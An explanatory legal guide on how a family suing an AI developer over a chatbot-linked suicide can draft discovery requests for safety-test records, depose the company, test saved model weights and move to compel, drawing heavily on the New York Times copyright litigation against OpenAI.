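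How exact a request must be also depends on what the requester can reasonably know. The Sedona Conference points out that an employee suing an employer usually has a fair idea of what files the employer keeps, while a customer does not. The family is in a position more like the customer's, so a less exact request should be acceptable at the start of the case. Once the developer has answered questions about its files, a judge may expect the family to use those answers to make its requests more exact.

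Many courts judge particularity by whether the other side can tell which documents the requester means. In 1973 a New York federal court ordered production of "all documents" submitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission in one investigation, because the defendant could identify them. Three years later the same court faulted IBM's demand for all documents relating to the employment of certain witnesses, which as written covered almost any paper that mentioned them. A clear request can still be too broad under the separate rules on relevance and proportionality.

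### Why safety tests are hard to name

These rules work well for a contract or board minutes, but a safety evaluation may have an internal name that nobody outside the company has heard. Engineers may run it on every saved version of the model and change the prompts or grading between versions. "The self-harm evaluation" could then mean forty different sets of results. The files may not contain the model's public name if engineers label versions by number or date.

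In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, publishers took a long time to work out what one project's files contained. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles, and OpenAI had a project on this problem called Project Giraffe. According to a motion for sanctions by News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes The New York Times, the name first appeared in June 2024, in a list of search terms from OpenAI. By the plaintiffs' account, they wrote to OpenAI about particular Giraffe datasets in February 2025 and moved to compel production in June. OpenAI answered that the publishers had asked for one dataset because they believed it contained an analysis of repeated text in users' conversations, and "That belief was mistaken." It also asked which of their existing requests covered the data.

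A request that describes a file by its purpose fails if the requester has guessed that purpose wrong, so it is safer to describe the file's contents or location.

Unfamiliar internal names can keep a requester from recognizing records even after they are produced. In May 2026 the publishers asked about a dataset that seemed to match 78 million ChatGPT conversations they had fought for months to get. OpenAI replied that the data had been available for inspection, alongside the training data, since April 2025. The publishers suspect that OpenAI either buried the dataset or lost track of it. OpenAI says they are trying to "rewrite history," according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Either way, the publishers apparently had access to the files for a year without knowing what they were. Rule 34 requires a party either to produce documents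 as it ordinarily keeps them or to label them to match the requests, so the family should also ask for an index that explains the folder names.

### "All documents" requests

Lawyers who don't know what a record is called are tempted to ask for everything on the subject. In their antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI, for example, X Corp. and xAI asked for all documents relating to Apple's internal policies on employees' use of generative AI. They argued that Apple had publicly praised the safety of OpenAI's products while restricting them at work.

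Magistrate Judge Hal Ray was not persuaded. In his May 2026 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he wrote that Apple might have restricted every AI tool, or might have thought OpenAI's products were the safest available and still wanted a policy. He ordered Apple to produce the policies themselves but not "all documents" about them.

The judge took a similar approach to Apple's agreement with Google. X and xAI wanted documents about how the agreement came about, the negotiations, and whether other companies had competed for it. He found the request too broad but ordered Apple to produce related documents that referred to potential exclusivity clauses.

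X and xAI lost because they could not connect the emails and drafts behind Apple's policies to an antitrust claim. Particularity did not decide either ruling, since Apple could find its own policies. A family suing over a death could much more easily connect drafts of a self-harm policy to its case, but it would still have to explain what the drafts might prove.

AI developers have lost this kind of motion too. In September 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang denied a request that OpenAI and Microsoft made in the copyright litigation for the contents of all the logs from an AI tool that the Times uses internally (Wang, 2025).

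### Finding out which records exist

The easiest place to start is the developer's own publications. A system card gives the model's public name and the categories of tests, so a family suing OpenAI could borrow the term "self-harm instructions" from the GPT-5 card. A safety framework, a company's published policy on the dangers it tests for and how it decides whether to release a model, may identify the committee that received the results. Incident reports can give the date the company says it noticed a problem. Court filings in other cases may contain the internal names that these publications leave out.

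Interrogatories come next. The Times asked OpenAI to identify the "existence, custodian, location, and general description" of documents reflecting user sessions. The family could adapt this:

> Identify each evaluation of how Model X responded, over more than one message, to users at risk of suicide. For each, state its internal name, the dates it ran, the versions tested, the team responsible and the system that stores the results.

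The federal limit of 25 interrogatories counts "discrete subparts" separately, so every detail should concern the same tests.

#### Deposing the company

Lawyers usually draft interrogatory answers, and they tend to do so cautiously. The family can ask follow-up questions only at a deposition, so the company's witness under Rule 30(b)(6) is very important.

In April 2026, Judge Wang explained in *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (Wang, 2026) why she had found OpenAI's witness in the copyright case unprepared. OpenAI had chosen an employee, Vincent Monaco, to testify on three topics, including its techniques for stopping models from repeating their training text. He had prepared for two to five hours, speaking only to lawyers. He could not estimate how many evaluations OpenAI had run on its output filter, or say whether the filter covered the Times's articles. He said "don't know" more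 than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times.

The company must prepare its witness using whatever information is reasonably available, including documents and former employees. The judge added that if a properly prepared witness still doesn't know the answer, the company may be bound by that response. A developer whose witness cannot say whether it ran a multi-turn test may therefore have trouble proving later that it did.

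Some of Monaco's ignorance may have been genuine. When a lawyer asked how many of something OpenAI had run (the public version of the order blacks out the word), he doubted that any single person knew. That is believable at a company where many engineers start their own tests, but a database of test runs could probably supply the number in seconds. He also said he could not name who else had written the project's code without looking at "the Git history," the log of who changed each file and when. The family's deposition notice should therefore list the systems the witness needs to consult beforehand, such as the run database, the code history and the team's meeting notes.

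Judge Wang gave the plaintiffs another 3.5 hours with Monaco, as the parties had agreed, and left open the possibility of 2.5 more at OpenAI's expense. She postponed a decision on sanctions. In March she had also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

News Plaintiffs say Monaco's answers in the second session, on April 8, revealed more Giraffe evaluations, some of which OpenAI then produced, and showed that OpenAI could already run searches it had told the court it could not. Much of the supporting testimony is redacted. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI says the accusations mischaracterize events and rest on routine discovery practices. The plaintiffs also asked for evaluations OpenAI had run since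 the litigation began. The judge refused without prejudice, meaning they could ask again.

By the time of that second session, fact discovery had closed and more than two years had passed since the Times's first requests. The family should try in the first few months to depose the company about its records. But Rule 30 ordinarily requires the other side's consent or the judge's permission to depose the same witness or company twice, so the family should get a written agreement that an early session on record-keeping will not prevent a later one on the facts.

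#### Agreeing on where to look

With the names of systems and teams, the two sides can agree on which data sources the developer will search and which terms it will use to search email and documents. The family should ask for a report of how many items each term finds in each source, which would show whether a term is useless or far too broad. The list of terms may also be informative, as the word "Giraffe" was.

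California judges sometimes set rules for how parties search for records. In *Chen v BMW*, the Santa Barbara County Superior Court told the parties to limit the number of searches, fairly divide the work of creating and reviewing the results, and put the output in a manageable form such as a spreadsheet.

The narrow requests come after all of this, but serving nothing until then would be risky because each round of requests takes at least a month. The family can begin with a short first set asking for policies, lists of evaluations, and "documents sufficient to show" how the developer stores its results. A few of these early requests should describe records by their function, so that they can cover projects whose names the family has never heard. In 2024, for example, the Times asked for documents about OpenAI's ability to identify and monitor sessions in which its products output copyrighted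 content.

### What the developer must say in reply

The developer must be specific too. Rule 34(b)(2)(B) and (C) require it to give specific reasons for any objection and to state whether it is withholding anything as a result. If it objects to only part of a request, it must produce the rest.

According to the rule's 2015 committee notes, the developer can state the limits of its search instead of listing every document it holds back. "We searched for results on the final version of Model X, from May 1 to June 10" would be a proper answer, and the family would know from it that the developer had not searched for tests of earlier versions.

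A vague answer usually reads something like, "Subject to and without waiving its objections, the developer will produce responsive documents located after a reasonable search." The family cannot tell what the developer searched or whether it is withholding anything. According to the law firm Fredrikson, a federal court in Florida described stock objections like "vague, overly broad and unduly burdensome" as "meaningless standing alone."

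Other evasions are harder to notice, such as offering something different from what the requester asked for. The Times asked for documents concerning the use of its content in training, and OpenAI offered to let the newspaper inspect the pretraining data. That data might show which articles OpenAI used, but it would not contain what employees wrote about using them.

A developer can also answer a request too literally. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no existing tool that could search for "News Plaintiffs' intellectual property." News Plaintiffs argue that this was wordplay, because OpenAI had already built tools to look for their articles. They cite a 1993 committee note against reading requests in an "artificially restrictive or hypertechnical manner." If an AI developer tells the family that it has no "suicide benchmark," the family would naturally ask next what the developer calls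 its tests on that subject.

Sometimes the developer makes no objection but seems to have searched carelessly. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies that he or she made a reasonable inquiry. *Discovery Remedies*, a chart from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, suggests challenging that certification when the other side "didn't look hard enough." The rule also covers signed discovery requests, which is another reason for the family's lawyers not to copy theirs from an old case.

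In California, the developer has 30 days to respond to each demand by agreeing to comply, saying that it cannot, or objecting, according to Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Discovery*. If it refuses to search an electronic source because of the burden or expense, section 2031.210 requires it to identify the type of source (text on FindLaw). The requester can therefore learn from an objection to searching "archived evaluation logs" that such logs exist.

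### Three requests, before and after

Suppose the developer released Model X on June 10, 2025, and its witness has testified that employees called the multi-turn self-harm test "Harbor" and first ran it in February 2025.

#### Record A

Before learning any of this, the family's lawyers might have written:

> All documents relating to the safety of Model X, including any testing for self-harm.

The developer would probably object that "safety" is vague, since it could cover anything from privacy to cyberattacks, and that the request has no time limit. It would add that hundreds of employees had written something about the safety of the model. In California it might also cite section 2031.030(c)(1), as a defendant did in a case described in Calaveras County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings* (2022) when the other side demanded "all writings" supporting its denial of liability. A judge would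 probably sustain much of the developer's objection. The lawyers can now do better:

> This request covers the evaluation that employees called Harbor and any other test of how Model X responded, over more than one message, to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. For each run between February 1 and June 10, 2025, on any version considered for release, the requester seeks (a) the settings file, test scripts and grading instructions, as they stood on the date of the run; (b) the full conversations and the score for each one, as JSON or CSV files, with run identification numbers; and (c) the reports, slides and messages that gave the results to anyone who took part in the release decision.

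The term "model version" in a request includes versions that the developer rejected. A bad safety test score on a rejected version could show that someone knew about the weakness.

The **date range** ends at release because the request is about what the company knew when it put the model on sale. If the family also wants tests from the months between the release and the death, it should ask for them in a separate request, so that a judge can refuse the later period and still grant the earlier one.

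The request identifies the **test type** by both code name and description. If it mentioned only the code name, Harbor, the developer could leave out a test that another team ran under a different name.

The file type matters because an expert will need to match each conversation to its score, which is very hard to do with a printout. Rule 34 lets the family specify the form of electronic files, and a developer that objects must say what form it will use instead. The family should ask its expert before choosing, because the developer need not produce the same data in a second form.

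The developer may still object to part (c) because messages are slow to search. The family could offer to limit that part to the agreed custodians without giving up the test results.

#### Record B

A first attempt might ask for "all documents concerning changes that made Model X more agreeable." The trouble is that "agreeable" is the family's word. Employees may have written about warmth, tone or user satisfaction, and the developer could truthfully say that it never made a change to increase agreeableness. A better version would be:

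> (a) Documents sufficient to show each change, between March 1 and June 10, 2025, to the reward design, rater instructions or training examples for Model X that employees expected to affect its warmth, tone, flattery or tendency to agree with users;
>
> (b) the launch review for each such change, with all comments; and
>
> (c) the results of any test of those qualities, or of responses to self-harm, on the last version before each change and the first version after it.

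The phrase "sufficient to show" limits the burden because the developer can choose a few documents that explain the change. The developer will probably choose the blandest ones, so part (b) covers every comment on one kind of file, where an employee who objected to the change is likely to have said so.

#### Record C

Record C is the easiest to describe because the family knows whose account it was:

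> All records of the developer's monitoring and review of account [number], from the first automated flag to the date the developer learned of the user's death, including the time, category and score of each flag, the reviewer's notes and actions, and the written policy the reviewer applied.

The word "all" should cause little trouble here, because the request concerns one person's account and the developer can easily tell what it covers. The main risk is that the moderation system uses a different account number from the one the user saw. The family can give the developer every email address and phone number the user might have registered, and ask in an interrogatory for the matching internal account numbers.

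### Search terms and AI-assisted review

This drafting is mostly unnecessary for email, memos and chat messages, because the developer's lawyers can find relevant ones by running agreed search terms or having AI review the documents. In AI-assisted review, software ranks or sorts documents by how relevant they seem, often after lawyers have labeled some examples. It can find an email expressing concern about flattery even if the email never uses the word "sycophancy."

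Engineers often keep safety test results in an experiment tracker, a database with a row for each run. A row might contain a version number, a label such as "sh_mt_v3" and a score of 0.71. A search for "suicide" or "self-harm" would miss that row. It could also miss a test conversation in which the simulated user says only that everyone would be better off without her. The same search across the training data might return millions of passages from novels and news stories.

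The current copy of a file in a code repository contains today's grading instructions, but the family needs the instructions from the day of the test. Those are in the repository's history, which an ordinary search of current files does not cover.

AI review can solve part of this. A capable model with access to the code could work out that "sh_mt" stands for "self-harm, multi-turn" and trace which settings produced which score. But it can review only what the lawyers have collected. If nobody exported the tracker, the review could be accurate and still miss record A. The usual quality checks might not reveal the gap either, since they tend to draw samples from the same collection.

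AI redaction tools can damage records on a large scale. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in a sample of 20 million conversations, and Judge Wang called the result "unusable." OpenAI later produced a version with fewer redactions.

When requesting records from a tracker, the family should ask for a database export instead of a search. The developer would list every run on the relevant versions between two dates, with all the columns, and then produce the files for the self-harm runs. An engineer could probably do this in an afternoon, and nobody would have to guess the right keywords. The family can likewise ask for just the relevant scripts and their history, since demanding the whole repository would bring trade secret objections.

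The dispute over those 20 million conversations gives the family some support. OpenAI (2025) told the court in November that it had offered to find potentially relevant logs by matching strings of words. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* describes the proposal as a keyword search to narrow the set. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her order in January 2026, the National Law Review reported.

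The two sides in that case had already agreed on the size of the sample, so the ruling does not entitle the family to a developer's entire tracker. But if the parties have identified 14 runs of Harbor, the family has a good argument for getting every conversation from those runs, including those that no search term would find. An expert needs the safe answers as well as the dangerous ones to calculate how often the model failed.

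## Asking to test the model when no record exists

Suppose the developer's witness testifies that nobody tested Model X in long conversations about self-harm before its release. Record A then does not exist, and rewording the request will not produce it. The family should still get that answer in writing, for use in its negligence claim. In California, a developer that says it cannot comply must also state whether the record never existed or has since been lost or destroyed. The family can find out how Model X would have behaved only if someone runs it.

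### No duty to create a record

A request for production covers only material that already exists. In *Musket Corporation v. Star Fuel of Oklahoma LLC et al* (2012), District Judge Miles-LaGrange refused to make a company prepare indexes of the emails and files on its computers, quoting an earlier decision that a party "cannot be required to prepare, or cause to be prepared" new documents just to satisfy an opponent's requests. For the same reason, the family can't use Rule 34 to make the developer run a new evaluation or write a report on why the model failed.

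Companies sometimes argue that because they have no duty to create documents, they can withhold data they already have. In *Sound Around v. Friedman*, a trade secrets case in New York, the plaintiff argued that it did not have to produce sales and commission figures because they were only raw data in its systems. Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker called that position "absolutely wrong," ordered production from the database, and awarded the defendants their fees and costs for the motion, according to The National Law Review's *What a New Rule 34 Ruling May Tell Us* (2026). Law360's *eDiscovery Quarterly* describes a similar dispute in *Primoris v. Air Products*, where the plaintiff refused to produce dashboards from a program that turns data into charts. The plaintiff said the dashboards were software and that it had no duty to create a document. The court disagreed on both points.

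In 2013, however, a federal court in Tennessee refused to compel sales reports that a carpet manufacturer would have had to build from archived and backup data, according to K&L Gates' *Watson Carpet & Floor Covering, Inc. v. Mohawk Ind., Inc* (2013). The family can reduce the risk of a similar refusal by requesting the data itself and having its own expert prepare the report. For example, if the developer has 3,000 old test conversations that nobody scored, the family can request them but probably cannot make the developer's staff score them.

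### The right to test

Rule 34(a)(1), reproduced by Crushendo, lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" items in the other side's possession, custody or control. California's section 2031.010 allows the same four things. The federal rule covers data stored in any medium, and a saved model consists of files of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. The family would therefore ask the developer for access to the saved model, and the family's expert would hold the test conversations.

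The developer may object that every new conversation is a document that did not exist before. That objection is weak because the rule expressly allows tests, and physical tests also create new information, such as the measurements an engineer takes when loading a ladder until it bends.

The developer's better argument is that testing would be intrusive. When the federal rules committee extended testing and sampling to electronic information in 2006, it wrote that it did not mean to create a routine right of direct access to another party's computer systems. So the family will need to explain why existing records aren't enough. Its explanation is good if nobody ran the test, but much weaker if the developer has already produced records of 14 runs of a suitable evaluation.

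Judges sometimes refuse inspections. In the New York copyright litigation, Judge Wang denied a request that Microsoft produce the index behind its search engine or make it available for inspection (*Magistrate Judge Wang denies discovery of Bing Index without prejudice*, 2025). The plaintiffs could ask again, and a search index differs enough from a chatbot that the ruling would not decide the family's request.

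### What happened when publishers inspected OpenAI's data

The same litigation includes a long inspection of OpenAI's training data, and the family's lawyers can learn from its problems. OpenAI had offered to let the publishers search the data themselves instead of telling them which of their articles it had used.

In a joint letter of November 1, 2024, The New York Times and Daily News told the court that OpenAI should do this work because only OpenAI had the information. OpenAI replied that it could not easily pick out the articles from several hundred terabytes of text, and that Rule 34 allowed it to offer the data for inspection as ordinarily kept.

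OpenAI had made the data available in early June, but the two sides did not agree on a protocol (the written rules for the inspection) until October 4. OpenAI supplied the storage, the software and a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a larger one). The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. By November they had spent 27 person-days on the search and said they were nowhere near done. They blamed OpenAI for installing software late and shutting down their searches. OpenAI said badly formed searches had overwhelmed the file system, and that the disruptions stopped once the publishers managed the machine's resources properly. Both sides agreed that the publishers had found millions of matches.

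On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' search data from one of two virtual machines. The publishers' lawyers and experts had spent over 150 hours searching since the start of the month (eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential*, 2024). They said they had lost a week's worth of results (Karpan, *NYT To OpenAI*, 2024) but had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional (MediaPost, *AI Data Wipe*).

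OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times asked for a change to one machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times was wrongly storing its searches. According to OpenAI, no data was lost and the Times only had to run the searches again.

Even if OpenAI is right, the family should not accept a similar arrangement for a model test. Repeating a search of the same files should give the same results, but a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. If the developer erases a dangerous reply, the expert may never be able to reproduce it.

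The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reported that the publishers later accused OpenAI of misstating its ability to search the data. The family should therefore ask the company's witness early on what tools the developer already uses to test its models. An existing tool that runs scripted conversations could avoid months of argument about how to set up a new one.

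Some plaintiffs have received copies instead. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by authors, the court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset under a security protocol. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains that the Times, by contrast, could examine ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room. A developer will almost certainly want to treat its model like source code, because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could run the model. The family should expect to test it on the developer's machines.

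### Designing the test

A first draft of the protocol might read:

> The requester's expert will test the saved version of Model X that answered account [number] on [date], with the system prompt, settings, memory and safety filters that applied to the account on that date. The expert will run 600 conversations from scripts fixed in advance. The system will save every conversation in full, including the settings and any filter action, and each side will receive a copy at the end of each day.

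The version needs an identification number because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. In a motion to compel against Microsoft, Daily News (2025) pointed out that the company had offered Copilot continuously under one name since the publishers sued. An expert could not tell from that name alone which model had answered a particular user.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message, usually where the user can't see it. A line telling the model to be warm, or to suggest a crisis hotline, could change many of its replies. The settings include temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. An expert who set it to zero would get more consistent answers, but those answers might not be typical of what users saw.

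Safety filters are separate programs that check messages and can block a reply. The expert should run the test with the original filters on, to match the product the user had. A second run with the filters off would help show whether the danger came from the model's training, which matters for record B. The developer may fairly object that the second run does not represent its product, so the protocol should keep the two sets of results separate.

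The developer will probably want an engineer in the room, but the test scripts may reveal the thinking of the family's lawyers, which the work-product rules can protect. As a compromise, the engineer could keep the system running without reading the conversations. A neutral technician could do this instead, and hold a sealed copy of the outputs until the expert's report is due.

#### The argument over the Times's prompts

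An expert who kept only the dangerous conversations would invite a dispute like the one over Exhibit J to the New York Times's complaint against OpenAI, an exhibit of examples in which ChatGPT reproduced Times articles. According to The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*, OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that this person needed tens of thousands of attempts, used deceptive prompts and exploited a bug.

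In a 2024 letter to the court, OpenAI sought the documents behind the outputs quoted in the complaint. The Times had withheld those documents as privileged and as work product. OpenAI was still pursuing the matter in March 2026, when it asked Judge Wang to order production of the prompts and outputs and allow it to depose the consultant who had worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

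In *Tremblay*, a magistrate judge issued an order reasoning that nobody could repeat the plaintiffs' tests without the exact prompts and account settings. The district judge overruled that order on work-product grounds, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025). In June 2026, another California court let Disney withhold prompts that had not produced material for its complaint against the image generator Midjourney (Tushnet, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, 2026).

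The family may have more to lose than Disney by withholding its unsuccessful tests. A copyright owner can argue that one copied article is an infringement, even if it took many attempts to produce. The family needs a failure rate, which depends on the total number of conversations tested. Five dangerous replies in 600 conversations is a rate 100 times higher than five in 60,000.

An expert who testifies may have less protection from discovery. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026), a federal court ordered a plaintiff in May 2026 to produce the prompts its expert had used to analyze documents with AI, but the district court later put the order on hold.

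### How many conversations to run

Suppose Model X gives a dangerous reply in 1 of every 200 conversations of the kind the expert is testing. Each conversation then has a 0.995 chance of being safe, so the chance that all *n* conversations are safe is 0.995ⁿ. That is about 0.61 for 100 conversations and 0.05 for 600.

| Conversations | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Failure rate that a clean result makes unlikely |
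|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | More than about 1 in 34 |
| 600 | 95% | More than about 1 in 200 |

The last column uses the usual 95 percent standard, meaning that if the true rate were higher than the figure shown, a clean result would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Dividing three by the number of conversations gives a quick estimate of that figure.

A developer that ran 100 conversations without a failure has therefore learned very little about a problem this rare, because it was more likely to miss the problem than to find it. Even 600 conversations without a failure would not prove that the model is safe. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the expert would have a 55 percent chance of seeing no failures, yet a million such conversations would produce about a thousand dangerous replies.

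A failure rate estimated from only a few failures is also very uncertain. Three failures in 600 tests would suggest a rate of 1 in 200, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 70.

These figures assume that the conversations are independent and resemble those of real users. If the expert runs one script 600 times, the result applies only to that script. It is better to use many scripts, choose them before the test starts, and report the results for each.

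Record B needs a much larger test, because the test has to determine whether the training change made the model worse. If the change doubled the failure rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, the expert would need roughly 4,700 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The family should work out this number before it agrees to a limit on runs.

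### Recreating the model that the user met

The expert could test today's public chatbot without a court order, but that chatbot may be quite different from the one the user had. The developer might have retired the earlier version and deleted its weights, unless it already had a duty to preserve them. Even with the weights, the developer may need old software to run the model as it ran at the time.

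Filters also change over time. OpenAI committed to fixing the bug that it said the Times had exploited, so the same prompts might not work now. Bloomberg Law reported that the 88 million output logs OpenAI had to produce predate its filter against reproducing protected books and articles. A new test with that filter on could not show how often ChatGPT had copied articles without it. Old conversations from the right period, if the family can get them, may be better evidence than anything its expert could produce now.

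Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which saves facts about the user and adds them to later conversations. Someone who had talked to Model X every night for months might have received replies that a new account would not. The expert needs the memory as it was on the day of the conversation, but the developer may have kept only the latest version.

If the chatbot searched the web or another collection of documents, the expert needs that material too. ACEDS's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now* reports that in a suit by Dow Jones, the AI search company Perplexity produced two snapshots of its retrieval system, totaling more than 300 terabytes. A developer without such snapshots may be unable to reconstruct the material the model received.

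Even a perfect copy of the model might not give the same replies, because of random sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, and picks one partly by chance. A different reply early in a conversation could lead the user to write something else, so a new conversation may soon have little in common with the original.

The expert can partly avoid this by loading the user's own chat log up to the message before a dangerous reply, then having the model generate the next reply 600 times. If 300 of those replies were dangerous, the developer would have trouble calling the original rare. If only one was, the family would know that their relative's reply was very unusual, and might do better to argue that the developer should have caught it.

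## Filing the motion in federal court

Suppose instead that record A does exist. The developer's witness has identified 14 runs of Harbor, and the family has requested the conversations and scores from all of them. The developer sends a nine-page summary and withholds the rest of the records, calling them burdensome to produce and confidential. In federal court, the family's next step is a motion to compel under Rule 37(a).

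### The steps in Rule 37(a)

Rule 37(a)(1), reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 37*, requires notice to "other parties and all affected persons." The parties receive notice through the court's electronic filing system. Anyone else whose documents or testimony the family wants needs separate notice. People whose data the developer holds are much harder to notify. In the New York copyright litigation, OpenAI (2025) complained that ChatGPT users had no opportunity to object before it had to hand over their conversations.

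Under Rule 37(a)(2), a motion to compel a developer that is a party to the lawsuit goes to the court where the case is pending, unlike a motion to enforce a subpoena against a nonparty.

Rule 37(a)(3)(B) allows the motion on four grounds: a witness refuses to answer a deposition question, a company fails to choose someone to testify for it, a party leaves an interrogatory unanswered, or a party does not produce documents or allow an inspection "as requested under Rule 34." EDRM's *Rule 37* shows that the words "fails to produce documents" were added in 2015. Before then, the fourth ground mentioned only inspection, although most parties were already sending copies.

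The family asked for conversations and got a summary, which Rule 37(a)(4) lets it treat as a failure to produce them.

Under Rule 37(a)(5), the side that loses the motion usually pays the other side's expenses for it. The judge can charge the lawyer who advised the refusal as well as the developer, and the developer cannot avoid paying by producing the conversations the day after the family files.

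The Supreme Court has interpreted the exception for a "substantially justified" position to cover a position that would satisfy a reasonable person. Few courts have ruled on AI safety tests, so a developer can probably meet that standard with a serious argument, though probably not with stock objections.

### What counts as a conference

Many motions fail because the lawyers did not really talk before signing the certification that Rule 37(a)(1) requires. In *Shuffle Master v. Progressive Games* (1996), a federal court in Nevada required two-way communication about each disputed request. It also expected the certification to give the names of the people who conferred, when and how they did so, and what they discussed. The local rules of the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco, require lawyers to speak to each other directly, so a letter, email or voicemail is not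 enough.

If the family's lawyers send a demand on Friday and file on Monday, the judge may deny the motion without considering the records. The family could usually file again after a proper conference, but it would lose several weeks and could not recover its expenses for the first motion. The judge can also deny the motion if the lawyers discuss one version of a request and then ask the judge to enforce a broader one.

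A good certification is short and specific:

> On April 14, counsel for both sides spoke by video for 50 minutes about Request 4. The requester offered to limit part (c) to five custodians and to accept the conversations under a protective order. The developer declined to produce conversations or scores from any run.

The developer can't block the motion by ignoring the family, because an attempt to confer also satisfies the rule. The certification would then list the unanswered calls and emails.

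Judges sometimes excuse a hurried conference between the parties. On October 14, 2025, the publishers suing OpenAI demanded that it commit to producing a full sample of ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI (2025), they moved to compel the next day without answering its offer to discuss which conversations were relevant. Magistrate Judge Wang granted the motion. But the two sides had already been negotiating about the logs for more than a year, so a family that has exchanged only two emails should not expect the same leniency.

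### Letters instead of long motions

Rule 16 lets a federal judge require a party to request a conference with the court before filing a discovery motion. Local rules and individual judges' standing orders add their own requirements, which can matter more in practice than the wording of Rule 37.

| | Northern District of California | Southern District of New York |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Often a joint letter, if the magistrate judge's standing order requires one; otherwise a formal motion | A letter asking the judge for an informal conference |
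| Contents | A formal motion quotes each request and response in full and explains why the request is proportional | A motion quotes each request and response word for word |
| Timing | A formal motion ordinarily needs 35 days' notice before the hearing; the last day to move on fact discovery is seven days after it closes | The judge's individual rules and scheduling order set the dates |

In New York, the judge may decide the dispute at the conference or on the letters alone, so the family might never write a full motion. Judge Wang similarly took up the publishers' motion at a regular discovery conference on October 29, two weeks after they filed it, and asked both sides for supplemental briefs.

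A joint letter in California might be limited to five pages for both sides together, which would leave the family about two and a half pages, too little to argue over 30 requests. The family's part should start with the conversations and scores, attach the relevant page of the witness's testimony, and leave minor disputes for later. Standing orders differ between judges in the same courthouse and change with little publicity, so the lawyers should check the judge's page on the court website just before filing.

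### Who has to prove what

The family must first show that the records are relevant. This should be easy for a test of the model in long conversations about self-harm, since the user had such conversations with the same model.

The developer must then justify its refusal. In *Blankenship v. Hearst Corp.* (1975), the Ninth Circuit said that a party resisting discovery carries a "heavy burden." A lawyer's statement that an export would be difficult is weak evidence, much weaker than a sworn declaration in which the engineer who runs the database estimates the hours required. The developer must also prove any claim of privilege.

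Both sides have to address proportionality. The 2015 amendment to Rule 26 did not make the requesting party prove every proportionality factor, because that party often cannot know what a search would cost. The family can explain why the test is important, and the developer can explain the expense.

If the developer replies that it has already produced everything, the family needs a specific reason to doubt it. An email mentioning a fifteenth run that isn't on the developer's list would be enough.

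### Objections and appeals

Rule 72(a) sets the 14-day limit for objecting to a magistrate judge's order and the standard the district judge applies. District Judge Sidney Stein explained that standard in *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), another ruling in the copyright litigation. An order is clearly erroneous only if the evidence leaves the district judge with a "definite and firm conviction" that the magistrate judge made a mistake. It is contrary to law if it misapplies or ignores a relevant statute, case or rule. Magistrate judges get substantial deference on ordinary discovery questions.

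District judges do sometimes overturn a magistrate judge's discovery order. On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang held that OpenAI had waived its right to keep confidential certain communications with its lawyers about deleting two training datasets made from pirated books. District Judge Stein rejected all three of her reasons and set the order aside 74 days later. He disagreed with her largely about the law of waiver. A party that objects only to how the magistrate judge weighed relevance against burden has a harder task.

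An objection does not automatically suspend the order. A Northern District of California rule treats the objection as denied if the district judge neither rejects it nor sets a briefing schedule within 14 days.

Immediate appeals of discovery orders are rare because federal appeals courts generally hear cases only after a final judgment, and a discovery order is not one. In *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* (2009), the Supreme Court held that even an order to disclose privileged material does not ordinarily qualify for an immediate appeal. A party can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal an important legal question, or ask the appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an emergency order correcting a lower court, but both requests usually fail. Someone outside the lawsuit can refuse to comply and appeal if held in contempt, but a party in civil contempt ordinarily has to wait until the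 case ends.

The family will therefore probably have to live with the magistrate judge's decision on record A, whichever way it goes.

### The ChatGPT logs, step by step

In the longest recent dispute over an AI developer's data, for example, the publishers asked OpenAI in May 2024 for chat logs "related to" their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search the logs because it kept them compressed, so the two sides began negotiating over a sample.

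Accounts differ on how many conversations the publishers first requested. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the Times demanded 1.4 billion, while National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) gives the initial request as 120 million. OpenAI's court filings explain the difference. On May 20, 2025, the publishers proposed a sampling method involving more than 1.4 billion logs, and they later asked Judge Wang to order a sample of 120 million.

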